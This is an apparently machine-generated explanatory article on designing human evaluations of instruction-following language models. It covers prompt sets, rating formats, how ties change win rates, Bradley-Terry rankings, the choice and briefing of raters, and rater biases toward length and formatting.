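# Human evaluation of instruction-following language models and the translation of evaluation sets

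## What a human evaluation of an instruction-following model consists of

In a human evaluation of a language model, people read what the model writes and judge how good it is. Researchers run such studies mostly on instruction-following models, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which carry out requests written in ordinary language. After its first training, a language model only continues text. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, gave instructions to GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, it mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop where an answer should end. Developers therefore add a second round of training, called instruction tuning. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) describes this as further training on requests paired with good answers, or on feedback about the model's own answers, so that the model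 can handle a wide variety of new requests.

Some requests have one right answer, so a program can check the reply, but much of what people type is not like this. Wang, Ivison and colleagues mention users who want their résumé formatted, a word pronounced or a piece of fan fiction written. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference answer. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *ChatEval* that these counts correlate rather weakly with human judgement on open-ended tasks.

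In two cases from *SELF-INSTRUCT*, the grade depended on a reader who understood what the request was for. One prompt asked for tips to help students control their nerves during class presentations. The reference answer was a reassuring paragraph about preparation, while the model's response was a list that recommended deep breaths and less caffeine. The two shared little wording, but the response received the top grade. Another prompt asked for an alliterative version of a sentence about David, who wears a hat every day. The reference was "David dons a derby daily." The model returned the original sentence practically unchanged and received the lowest grade.

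### The parts of a study

Every human evaluation of an instruction-following model has prompts, model responses, raters, a question the raters answer, and a rule for turning their ratings into a result. Each of these parts can affect the result.

The prompts stand in for everything that users might ask, so the results apply only to requests of similar kind and difficulty. If the prompts are too easy, good models look alike. The Vicuna Team (2023), university researchers who built the chatbot Vicuna, complained within months of the release of the *SELF-INSTRUCT* prompts that the best chatbots answered them so well that people had trouble telling the responses apart.

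The responses are samples, because a model usually picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Wang, Kordi and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the output close to repeatable. In *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, a study of Japanese models, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) set it to 0.95, so a second run would have given the judge different texts to read.

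Raters may be the researchers themselves, hired experts or members of the public. They may rate a single response on a scale (an absolute rating) or say which of two responses to the same prompt is better (a pairwise comparison). *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) is based on absolute ratings along several dimensions. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used both methods, asking raters first whether each response was acceptable by itself and then which of the two was more helpful.

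The rule for combining individual judgments into an overall result gets the least attention and can distort the findings most. The Vicuna Team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, score responses from Vicuna and ChatGPT to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, so Vicuna earned 92% of ChatGPT's total. But Vicuna's response scored as well as or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions. The first figure suggests near parity, while the second means that ChatGPT did better on most questions. The team put the more favorable result in its title, with an asterisk leading to the words "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

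Ties need a rule as well. Sun and colleagues count each tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ties/2) / (wins + ties + losses)

Suppose a model has 32 wins, 20 ties and 28 losses. Its win rate is 52.5% if researchers count each tie as half a win, 53.3% if they drop the ties, and 40% if they keep the ties in the total but give no credit for them. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret if readers don't know how ties were counted.

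### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. A study can be reliable without being valid. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a report on a small instruction-following model from Stanford, shows the model naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although it stopped being the capital in 1974. Three raters might compare this answer with a clumsier one that correctly names Dodoma and, without checking the fact, all prefer the wrong answer because it reads more smoothly. If they make the same choice a month later, their ratings are perfectly reliable but not valid as a measure of which model answers correctly.

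The Vicuna Team found something similar with GPT-4 as the rater. Its scores were relatively consistent, but it was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. Repeating a study can expose poor reliability, but detecting poor validity requires comparing the ratings with outside evidence, such as checked facts or whether a program runs.

The validity of an evaluation also depends on the claim it is used to support. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested a range of models on factual knowledge, reasoning and coding, and found that preference ratings, whether from people or from GPT-4, did not reflect differences in ability that those tests revealed. The ratings may still have accurately recorded which responses people liked, but they were poor evidence of which model was more capable.

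### The first small studies

*SELF-INSTRUCT* presented a way of training GPT-3 on instructions it had generated itself, and many later projects followed the pattern of its evaluation. To test the result on something closer to everyday use than academic benchmarks, some of the authors thought of areas where people might want help, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote 252 instructions, each with a reference answer. They argued that ordinary crowdworkers could not judge many of the tasks, since a rater might have to assess a program or a formula in logic, so two of the authors who had written the instructions rated the outputs.

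The two evaluators agreed on standards beforehand and then worked independently. A spreadsheet showed them the instruction, the reference answer and the models' responses, in random order and without the models' names. They gave an A to a valid and satisfying response, a B to an acceptable one with minor flaws, a C to a relevant one with significant errors, and a D to an irrelevant or invalid one. Untuned GPT-3 failed on nearly all the instructions. The self-trained version did far better than versions trained on public instruction data. When A and B both counted as success, its success rate was 5 percentage points below that of OpenAI's first instruction-tuned GPT-3.

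The raters reached a kappa of 0.58 on the four grades, or 0.57 in the paper's main text. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what the raters' habits of answering would produce by chance. It rose to 0.75 when the grades were merged into acceptable (A or B) and unacceptable (C or D), so a good part of the disagreement was over A versus B or C versus D. The published scores come from only one of the two raters, though the other's grades reportedly showed the same trends. One rater's taste is not enough to explain the large differences in the study, but it could much more easily explain the 5-point gap, which is about 13 responses on 252 prompts.

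The Stanford group behind *Alpaca* reused the 252 prompts a few months later. Five student authors made blind pairwise comparisons between Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won by 90 to 89. In their post, Taori and colleagues concluded that the two models performed very similarly, but warned that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often. They did not explain what happened to the prompts not covered by these 179 results, so the number of ties, if any, is unclear.

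The 80 Vicuna questions date from the same month, March 2023. The Vicuna Team chose eight categories, among them roleplay, coding and rough numerical estimation, had GPT-4 write questions for each, and kept ten per category. GPT-4 also judged the responses. Soon afterwards, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that its verdicts often depended on the order of the responses. When they gave GPT-4 the same pairs again in reverse order, its verdict changed on 37 of the 80 questions. Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT was 51.3% when its response came first and 23.8% when it came second.

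To test possible remedies, the researchers compared human verdicts with those of model judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. Three of the authors independently judged all 80 pairs of responses as win, tie or loss, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. They saw the responses in random order, spent about three minutes on each pair, and took the majority verdict. GPT-4 in its usual set-up matched the human majority on 52.7% of questions, and on 62.5% when the researchers had it write out its reasons first and averaged its scores over both orders of the responses.

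The individual raters matched the majority on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0% of questions, a mean of 71.7%, with an average kappa of 0.54. Wang, Li and colleagues call this good agreement, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. If every question had a majority, at least two of the three raters would match it each time, so the mean could not fall below 66.7%. A mean of 71.7% would then imply that all three agreed on only 12 of the 80 questions. Questions that split three ways, with one vote each for win, tie and loss, would change that count somewhat. These majority votes are enough to show that GPT-4's usual verdicts were poor, but too coarse to rank two judges that score nearly the same.

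Later projects still used these 80 verdicts to measure small differences. Chan and colleagues used them to test a judge made of several copies of a model that debate one another. With GPT-4, debate raised accuracy from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two questions.

Later work reused the prompts more than the human judgments. Wang, Ivison and colleagues merged the two sets into one of 332 prompts and recruited 18 raters, all researchers or students. Both sets also went into AlpacaEval, a widely used collection of 805 prompts drawn from five earlier sources. Sun and colleagues translated the 80 questions into Japanese by hand and proofread them. With GPT-4 as the judge, their best model reached a win rate of 54.37% against an OpenAI model. They describe this as a significant win, though it is three and a half questions more than an even split of the 80. *VinaLLaMA* (2023) reports results on a Vietnamese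 version, also judged by GPT-4.

For *PLUG* (2023), a study of training across languages, professional translators translated all 805 AlpacaEval prompts into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, each working into their native language. Two native speakers per language then judged responses to 80 randomly chosen prompts and agreed with each other 78.0% of the time. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reused these translations.

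MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn requests that succeeded the Vicuna questions, has been reused in a similar way. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) translated it into five languages and had people check the quality. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, still gives scores on both the English original and a Japanese translation, with a current OpenAI model as the judge. Prompt sets of this size, along with their flaws, stay in use long after the models they were first used to compare.

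### An example study with 80 prompts

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new model B gives better responses than its older model A. It collects one response from each model to each of 80 English prompts, 160 responses in all, and three raters judge all of them. In the usual notation, the number of prompts is N = 80 and the number of ratings per prompt is K = 3. Pairwise comparison would yield 240 verdicts, and absolute rating would yield 480 grades. At three minutes per comparison, the pace of the Vicuna raters, each rater would need four hours.

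The team also plans a Spanish version, because it wants to know whether any lead that B has in English holds for people who write to it in Spanish. Four of the 80 prompts look like this:

| Name | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Message | A friend of mine has just lost their job and has stopped answering calls. Write a short text message I could send. |
| Letter W | Write a four-line poem about the sea in which every line begins with the letter W. |
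| Paint | My bedroom is 12 feet by 15 feet with an 8-foot ceiling. One gallon of paint covers 350 square feet. How many gallons do I need for two coats on the walls? |
| Thanksgiving | Write a toast for our family's Thanksgiving dinner. My sister's new husband is joining us for the first time. |

The message prompt is the most open-ended of the four, and two sensible raters could easily prefer different responses. It also looks the easiest to translate, although a Spanish translator has to choose between *amigo* and *amiga* because the English doesn't state the friend's sex.

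Anyone can check at a glance whether a response to the letter W prompt meets its condition, but nobody can score the poem mechanically. English has plenty of opening words, such as *when*, *waves* and *we*. Spanish has very few words that start with W, most of them borrowed, so a faithful translation would set a much harder task. Programs that check such conditions also have to change with the language. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), which tested models in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, modified the checking code of a standard instruction-following test for each language.

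The paint prompt has a right answer. The walls measure 432 square feet, so two coats must cover 864 square feet, which takes about 2.5 gallons, and the buyer needs three. A reader in Madrid would use metres and litres, but converting the figures would change the calculation the model has to do. The Thanksgiving toast prompt assumes a holiday that many Spanish-speaking readers have never celebrated, and a rater who does not know the custom may have trouble telling a fitting toast from an odd one.

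## Choosing the question that raters answer

Suppose both models answer the message prompt well, but model B's text is slightly warmer. A rater asked whether each response is acceptable will accept both, so the models tie. If the rater has to pick the better response, model B wins. Both results are correct, but they support different claims. The team has to choose the question before rating starts, because it can't work out afterwards how raters would have answered a different one.

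### Absolute ratings

An absolute rating indicates how good a response is by itself, which a ranking can't do. Zhang and colleagues defend the design of HELM Instruct with an example from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. GPT-4's rating there was 1162 at the time, which put it ahead of Vicuna-33B, but a reader could not tell from the number whether GPT-4 made things up in 1% or 50% of its answers.

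HELM Instruct collected four models' responses to prompts from seven sources, with at most 100 prompts per source. Raters graded every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each criterion had its own question and description of the five grades. Every response got grades from two crowdworkers on each of two platforms and from two model judges.

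GPT-4 had the highest average in 10 of the 20 combinations of criterion and rater group, and was strongest on helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, came first on understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin. Many models were close to the maximum on understandability, and scores were lowest on helpfulness and conciseness, so a developer could see where the models still had room to improve.

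The near-perfect scores also show the format's main weakness. If two responses both earn a 5, the grades can't show which is better, even if every reader would prefer the second. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of bias in model judges, makes the same point about subtle differences between responses graded one at a time. Averages lose information too, so it helps to publish how often each grade occurred. A model with grades of 3 and 5 has the same mean as one with two 4s, but a user may care a lot about the 3.

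Absolute grades also depend on how strict the rater is, so each rater should grade both models. Strictness can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that Arena voters' absolute verdicts on unchanged models grew harsher while their comparisons held steady.

Absolute ratings suit claims about a level of quality, such as whether a model is good enough to release. They also save work when there are many models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 80 prompts takes 3,600 comparisons per rater, while rating each response separately takes 800 ratings.

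### Accept or reject

The simplest absolute scale has two grades. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues told raters to accept a response only if it answered the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. The 18 raters judged three pairs of models on the 332 prompts. Each pair included Tülu 65B, the researchers' own 65-billion-parameter model, and one other model: ChatGPT, a 7-billion-parameter Tülu, or a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on data from human-written sources.

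In about 120 cases, two raters judged the same pair of responses. They agreed on acceptability 84% of the time. Their agreement on which response was more helpful was 0.72 out of 1, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. This doesn't prove that acceptability is the easier question, because the two scores are calculated differently and raters agree by chance more often when they choose between two options than among three.

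When GPT-4 compared two models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model, it preferred the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 48.6% of the time and the large model trained on human-written data 43.4% of the time. Human raters, however, found the larger model's responses acceptable more often. Wang, Ivison and colleagues conclude that comparisons judged by a model may not reveal a model's deficiencies. That is plausible, since GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different words in the responses. But the two evaluations differed in more than the question. GPT-4 judged 805 prompts and the people judged 332, and no human rater compared these two models directly. The reversal is a good reason to ask about acceptability as well as preference, but it can't show how much the question alone matters.

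Accept-or-reject questions work best where a response either does its job or fails. For example, a buyer who follows the answer to the paint prompt either buys enough paint or doesn't. For the Thanksgiving toast, both models would probably pass every time, so the team would learn almost nothing about which is better.

### Pairwise comparison, with and without ties

Pairwise comparison picks up small differences because the rater sees both responses together and doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. But according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, comparisons amplify unimportant differences in tone and style. They also don't show how good a response is, since the winner may be a bad response that beat a worse one. Pairwise comparison suits a team that wants to know whether a new model improves on an old one.

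The team then has to decide whether raters may call a tie. Wang, Ivison and colleagues offered five choices: a tie, or either response being slightly or clearly better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 40,000 human comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, offered no tie. Raters had to call one response slightly better, better or much better, unless neither was valid. Ties arose only when the researchers averaged three raters' scores and rounded the result to zero. A tie in that data therefore means that raters disagreed about which response was better, while elsewhere it usually means that one rater saw no meaningful difference.

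Allowing ties is usually safer than forbidding them, with a "slightly better" option for weak preferences. The argument for forbidding ties is that weak preferences are still informative. If raters slightly prefer B in 55 cases out of 100, the team can see this only if raters have to choose, and a tie option lets tired raters avoid deciding. But forcing a choice is a problem when neither response is better. *Amulet* (2025), a study of model judges for conversations, describes a preference pair that consisted of "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!", and calls for a tie label. Random choices on such pairs will roughly cancel out over a large study, but habits such as picking the longer response or the one on the left won't unless the design balances them.

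Frequent draws may reflect the requests more than how evenly matched the two models are. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of results were draws. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but the closeness of the two models' overall ratings made little difference.

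In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found a stronger link between ties and closeness. Among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% where the win rate was within 10 points of an even split. Lee measured closeness from each pair's own votes rather than from overall ratings, so both findings can be true. Similar writing also makes ties more likely. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that versions of the same model tied in 44% of Arena votes and unrelated models in 35%. A tie can therefore come from an easy prompt, similar writing or equal ability. If both models correctly answer "three gallons" to the paint prompt, the tie mostly shows that the prompt was easy for them.

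### When both responses are bad

Chatbot Arena has a fourth button for cases where both responses are bad. Chen and colleagues describe voters as pressing it when even the better response falls below their threshold for acceptable quality, so the button adds an absolute judgement to a comparison. Voters used it in about 17% of the 1.26 million votes that the researchers studied, so a study without it may miss many failures. The button doesn't replace a question about acceptability, because a vote for B doesn't show whether A was also acceptable.

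The guidelines have to separate a "both bad" option from an ordinary tie. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters use "Tie" for two responses of similarly high quality and "Both Fail" when neither adequately answers the request or both contain significant errors. The tie in *How Far Can Camels Go?* covered both cases. The fourth label in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) combines "both bad" with "cannot judge", so its count mixes failures by the models with faults in the questions, which need different fixes.

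Researchers often remove these votes before they calculate a ranking. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes them from its Arena analysis, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped a pair if any rater found neither response valid. Removing them makes sense for a ranking, because they favour neither model. But they should still appear in the published results, because without them readers can't tell whether two models both failed or both succeeded on, say, a fifth of the prompts.

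### Asking the same people both ways

If absolute ratings and preferences measured the same thing, a person who gave response A a 4 and response B a 2 would also prefer A when shown both. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible responses. The 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, graded single responses from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items reshuffled, they chose the better of the two responses and marked the difference as small or large, or stated no preference. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

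This experiment did not support many researchers' assumption that people agree more on preferences than on grades. On the full scales, the raters' kappa was 0.48 for single grades and 0.43 for preferences. When the researchers turned each person's grades into preferences by checking which response had the higher grade, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for the preferences raters gave directly.

The labels themselves changed with the question. The same person's grades and direct choices gave the same result (A, B or no preference) only 60% of the time, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.55. Only about a quarter of the items that raters strongly disagreed about in one format also drew strong disagreement in the other.

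Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. But nobody answered the same question twice, so some of the 40% mismatch may be people changing their minds. On the full data, a person's grades and preferences matched better, with a kappa of 0.50, than two people's answers to the same question did, so changing the rater mattered at least as much as changing the format. Even so, a team can't assume that grades will reproduce the preferences it would have got by asking for them directly.

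### How the treatment of ties changes a win rate

Suppose the three raters in the example compare all 80 pairs and may call ties. Of their 240 verdicts, 108 go to model B, 72 go to model A and 60 are ties. B's win rate depends on how the team treats the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 108 / 180 | 60.0% |
| Count each as half a win | (108 + 30) / 240 | 57.5% |
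| Forbid them; undecided raters split evenly | (108 + 30) / 240 | 57.5% |
| Forbid them; undecided raters choose B three times in four | (108 + 45) / 240 | 63.8% |
| Forbid them; undecided raters choose A three times in four | (108 + 15) / 240 | 51.3% |

The first two rows describe the same votes. B leads A by 36 verdicts in both, and only the total changes. Dropping ties measures how often raters prefer B when they have a preference. Counting ties as half a win includes all 240 verdicts and moves the rate towards 50%. Either rule is fine if the team chooses it in advance and publishes all three counts, so that readers can calculate the other figure.

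Forbidding ties, by contrast, changes the data. The last two rows could come from raters who pick the longer response when they see no real difference. B's lead grows if its responses are usually longer, and almost disappears if A's are. No formula can remove this effect later, because the forced votes look exactly like real preferences.

Lee compared several ways of handling ties in Arena votes by measuring the margin, the distance between a win rate and 50%. For a closely matched pair of models, at the tenth percentile of margins, the margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties counted as half-votes, and 9.3 with every tie counted against one of the models. Lee estimated that reliably detecting the difference would take 186, 300 and 385 votes, respectively. The first figure leaves out tied votes, which a study would still have to collect, so the increase from 186 to 300 overstates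 how many extra votes a study would need to collect if it counted ties as half-votes.

### From votes to a ranking

With two models, a win rate is enough. With more, researchers usually need a way to combine results from many different pairs, and the most common is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model one score. If A's score is a and B's is b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

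where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Dividing B's chance of winning by A's gives the odds in B's favour, which equal exp(b − a). The difference between the scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds:

b − a = ln(P(B beats A) / P(A beats B))

In the example, B wins 60% of the decisive verdicts. Its odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and ln(1.5) is about 0.405, so B's score is 0.405 higher than A's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 0 and 0.405 give the same prediction as scores of 10 and 10.405.

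Leaderboards often scale scores so that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, as in the Elo system for chess players. A 60% win rate is then a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If the team counts ties as half a win, the rate falls to 57.5% and the lead to about 53 points. Two leaderboards that treat ties differently can therefore show different gaps for the same votes.

The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats a third model, C, in 70% of decisive votes, or odds of about 2.33. The odds of B over C should then be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, a win rate of about 78%. With many models, such predictions won't all match the votes exactly, so a program searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

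The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when many comparisons were draws. One common fix counts a draw as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two models' scores together. Tang and colleagues found that leaving draws out of the Bradley–Terry updates instead improved predictions of later Arena results, including draws, by about 1% on average. The gain is small, but it fits their view that a draw is weak evidence of equal ability.

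A 1970 version by the statistician Roger Davidson adds a parameter, ν, for ties. If d is B's lead in score, the chances of a B win, an A win and a tie are in the proportions exp(d/2), exp(−d/2) and ν, so a larger ν means more ties. For the example's 108 B wins, 72 A wins and 60 ties, d is 0.405, the same as when the team drops the ties, and ν is about 0.68. The team can then report B's lead and the frequency of ties separately.

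Giving each model a single score is still a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent all three results. Bakshi and colleagues found a subtler failure in 1.8 million Arena votes. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. The researchers attribute this to closely related models sharing most of their traits, so that voters decide on the few details that differ. With ties dropped, the difference in log-odds between versions of the same model was 1.37 times what the scores predicted, or 1.19 times with ties counted as half-wins. Correcting for this barely changed the overall order of the leaderboard. But a team comparing a new version with an old one should have people judge the two directly, as in the example, rather than subtract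 their leaderboard scores.

### One overall verdict or separate criteria

Raters can grade or compare responses as a whole, or on separate criteria such as accuracy, helpfulness and tone. Separate judgments can show why one model does better than another, which an overall verdict does not, and they can support claims about a particular quality.

One argument for an overall verdict is that people take or leave a model's whole response, and what matters in it changes with the request. Brevity matters a lot in a text message to an unhappy friend and very little in the paint calculation. A rater can adjust for this without a formula. Overall verdicts are also more decisive. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk with two unnamed models at once and compare them on four criteria and overall. Participants called a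 tie in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety but in only 10% of overall judgements.

A decisive verdict may still rest on the wrong reasons. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about smelly gym shoes, where one response is two sentences and the other is a long list of steps. Two raters may agree that the list is more complete and less concise, but vote for different responses because they weigh those qualities differently. Their overall votes would show the disagreement but not its cause. Overall votes also wouldn't show whether a response won despite a factual error, as the smoother answer about Tanzania's capital might.

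The case for separate criteria is that models have different strengths and users have different needs. Petrova and colleagues ranked Grok 3, a model from xAI, second of 28 for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style, a difference that would matter to someone choosing a model for technical work. Criteria can also conflict within a single comparison. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and in 10.2% of pairs the rater preferred different responses on different criteria.

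However, many criteria produce little information on ordinary prompts. In *PRIMEAPE*, 94.6% of safety judgements and 72.4% of truthfulness judgements were ties, against 13.8% for overall quality. Raters rarely have a reason to compare the safety of two toasts or two poems about the sea, so Petrova and colleagues recommend special scenarios for such qualities. Tie rates also varied widely between languages, from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French for naturalness. The models may have been more evenly matched in French than in Hindi, but the raters may also have had different ideas of when to call a tie. If the team needs a single winner, separate ratings leave the researcher, rather than the rater, to decide how much each criterion counts, but readers can at least see that decision.

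Extra questions also take time. The *PRIMEAPE* raters spent an average of 12 minutes per pair, partly because they had to write a reason for each of five verdicts. At that pace, each rater in the example would need 16 hours instead of four. Since the team wants to know whether B's responses are better in general, its main question should be an overall comparison with a tie option. Asking whether each response is acceptable adds information about quality that the comparison lacks. An accuracy question is worth the time on prompts like the paint calculation, where raters can check the answer.

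## Choosing, briefing and blinding the raters

Asking raters about accuracy only helps if they can tell whether an answer is right. Anyone with a calculator can check the paint answer, but far fewer people could check advice about drug doses or tax law. The team therefore has to look at its prompts before choosing raters.

### The usual pools of raters

| Raters | What they know | Cost | Likely bias |
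|---|---|---|---|
| The study's authors | What each prompt is for, and often its subject | No fee, but many hours of research time | Towards their own model |
| Colleagues and students | How language models tend to fail | Little or no fee | Towards technical users' tastes, or the result their colleagues want |
| Domain experts | Whether the content is correct | The highest fees | Towards professional standards that ordinary users may not share |
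| Paid crowd workers | What an ordinary reader knows | Often $12–16 an hour | Towards responses that look good on a quick read |
| The public | What they wanted when they wrote the prompt | No fee, but the website has to attract visitors | Towards the tastes of whoever visits |

Authors are convenient raters for a first look but a poor choice for a published comparison that includes their own model. Hiding the models' names may not be enough, because someone who has read hundreds of a model's responses can often recognise its style. In the example, nobody who worked on model B should rate it.

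Crowd workers are easy to find, but their ratings can differ a lot from those of experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median kappa of 0.33 between the two groups, with the crowd giving higher ratings. The researchers suspect that crowd workers responded more to a writer's good intentions than to what the message said.

Agreement among crowd workers doesn't show that they are right. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites SummEval, a set of rated machine-written summaries. Its crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than its experts did at first (0.49 against 0.41), but the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowd workers also tended to give a summary similar scores on every criterion. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round of rating.

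The choice of platform also affects data quality. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies with their own participant panels supplied better data than marketplaces that draw on other firms' panels, and cost less per usable response despite higher fees. As Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* points out, the result favours Prolific, a recruitment company that funded the study and employs its lead author.

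Members of the public have one advantage over other raters in that they judge answers to their own questions, but nobody can make them read carefully. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that some visitors may vote before reading both responses, or favour the model that replies faster.

### A worked procedure

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected human verdicts to test model judges against, and a small team could largely copy the procedure they describe in *HREF*. For each of 438 prompts, they made four pairs of responses, always including one from the same Llama model, and collected four ratings of each of the 1,752 pairs.

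The researchers recruited native English speakers on Prolific who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% from earlier work. Fifty people took a test of ten pairs in which one response was clearly better. Candidates had to get nine right, and the researchers hired 16. At that rate, the team in the example would have to test about ten people to find its three raters. Such a test screens out people who are careless or misunderstand the task, but the pairs are too easy to show who would notice a subtle mistake.

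Under the guidelines, raters had to judge which response followed the instruction precisely, was more helpful, sounded natural and was factually accurate, and finally which one they preferred aesthetically. In the first of two worked examples that followed, a one-sentence answer about the AK-47 was rated better than a rambling one. In the second, both responses gave a wrong average, and the better one was closer to the true figure of 4.8.

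The second example is more useful because raters need the most help with borderline cases. For the example study, the guidelines could cover a paint answer that gives 2.5 gallons but doesn't tell the buyer to get three, a lovely poem with only three of its four lines starting with W, and a warm toast that leaves out the new husband. A pilot on about ten extra prompts would reveal more such cases. Those prompts should stay out of the final 80 because the team will have adjusted its rules to fit them.

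Lyu and colleagues paid raters $16 an hour rather than per item, so raters gained nothing by rushing. They told raters to expect less than a minute on short items and five to ten minutes on long ones. The average was about 180 seconds, so the 7,008 ratings took roughly 350 hours and cost about $5,600 before platform fees. The example needs 12 hours of rating, or $192 at the same wage, if the extra questions about acceptability and accuracy take no additional time.

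Each of the 16 raters gave 438 ratings on average, about 22 hours of work. A small group like this learns the guidelines well, but each person's taste has a large effect on the result. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, instead used 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowd-work platform, and allowed each at most 20 ratings. The example, with three raters and 80 prompts, is much closer to the first design, so training the raters is worth the effort.

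Raters in HREF called a tie only 4.9% of the time, though they could do so when they saw no difference in quality. The question about aesthetics may partly explain this, because it gives raters a reason to choose between two equally useful responses.

The researchers also swapped the two responses at random. Order can affect people as well as model judges, and the experts in Wu and Aji's study favoured the response shown second. With only 80 prompts, random swapping could easily put model B first 47 times, so it is better to put it first for exactly 40 prompts per rater and choose those prompts at random.

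Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, inserted responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these lower than the other response more than 97% of the time. Wu and Aji made workers wait 20 seconds before they could submit, which prevents instant clicking but doesn't guarantee reading. The team should settle its rules for excluding raters before it sees which model is ahead. Otherwise it may be tempted to exclude mainly raters who preferred the model it didn't want to win.

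### Length, formatting and tone

Even attentive raters respond to things other than quality. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 of the Vicuna questions in 12 ways, with or without deliberate errors and in about 50 or 100 words. One of the badly wrong answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowd workers gave long answers with several major factual errors an Elo score of 1025 and short, correct ones 970, which implies that the wrong answers would win 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Experts gave the wrong answers 892 and the correct ones 1029, so the correct answers would win 69% of the time.

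These experts were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, not specialists in the questions' subjects, so they may just have read more carefully. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their exact scores are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is large.

Later studies with real models found the same preference for length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a response one standard deviation longer than average received 5.56 more rating points, after adjustment for the prompt, the model and the position on screen. Lists and headings raised the rating by 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. When people compared two responses from the same model, the length effect fell to 1.84. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits Chatbot Arena voters reward. Structured formatting (0.17) and wordiness (0.16)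 scored higher than factual correctness (0.11) and a confident manner (0.10).

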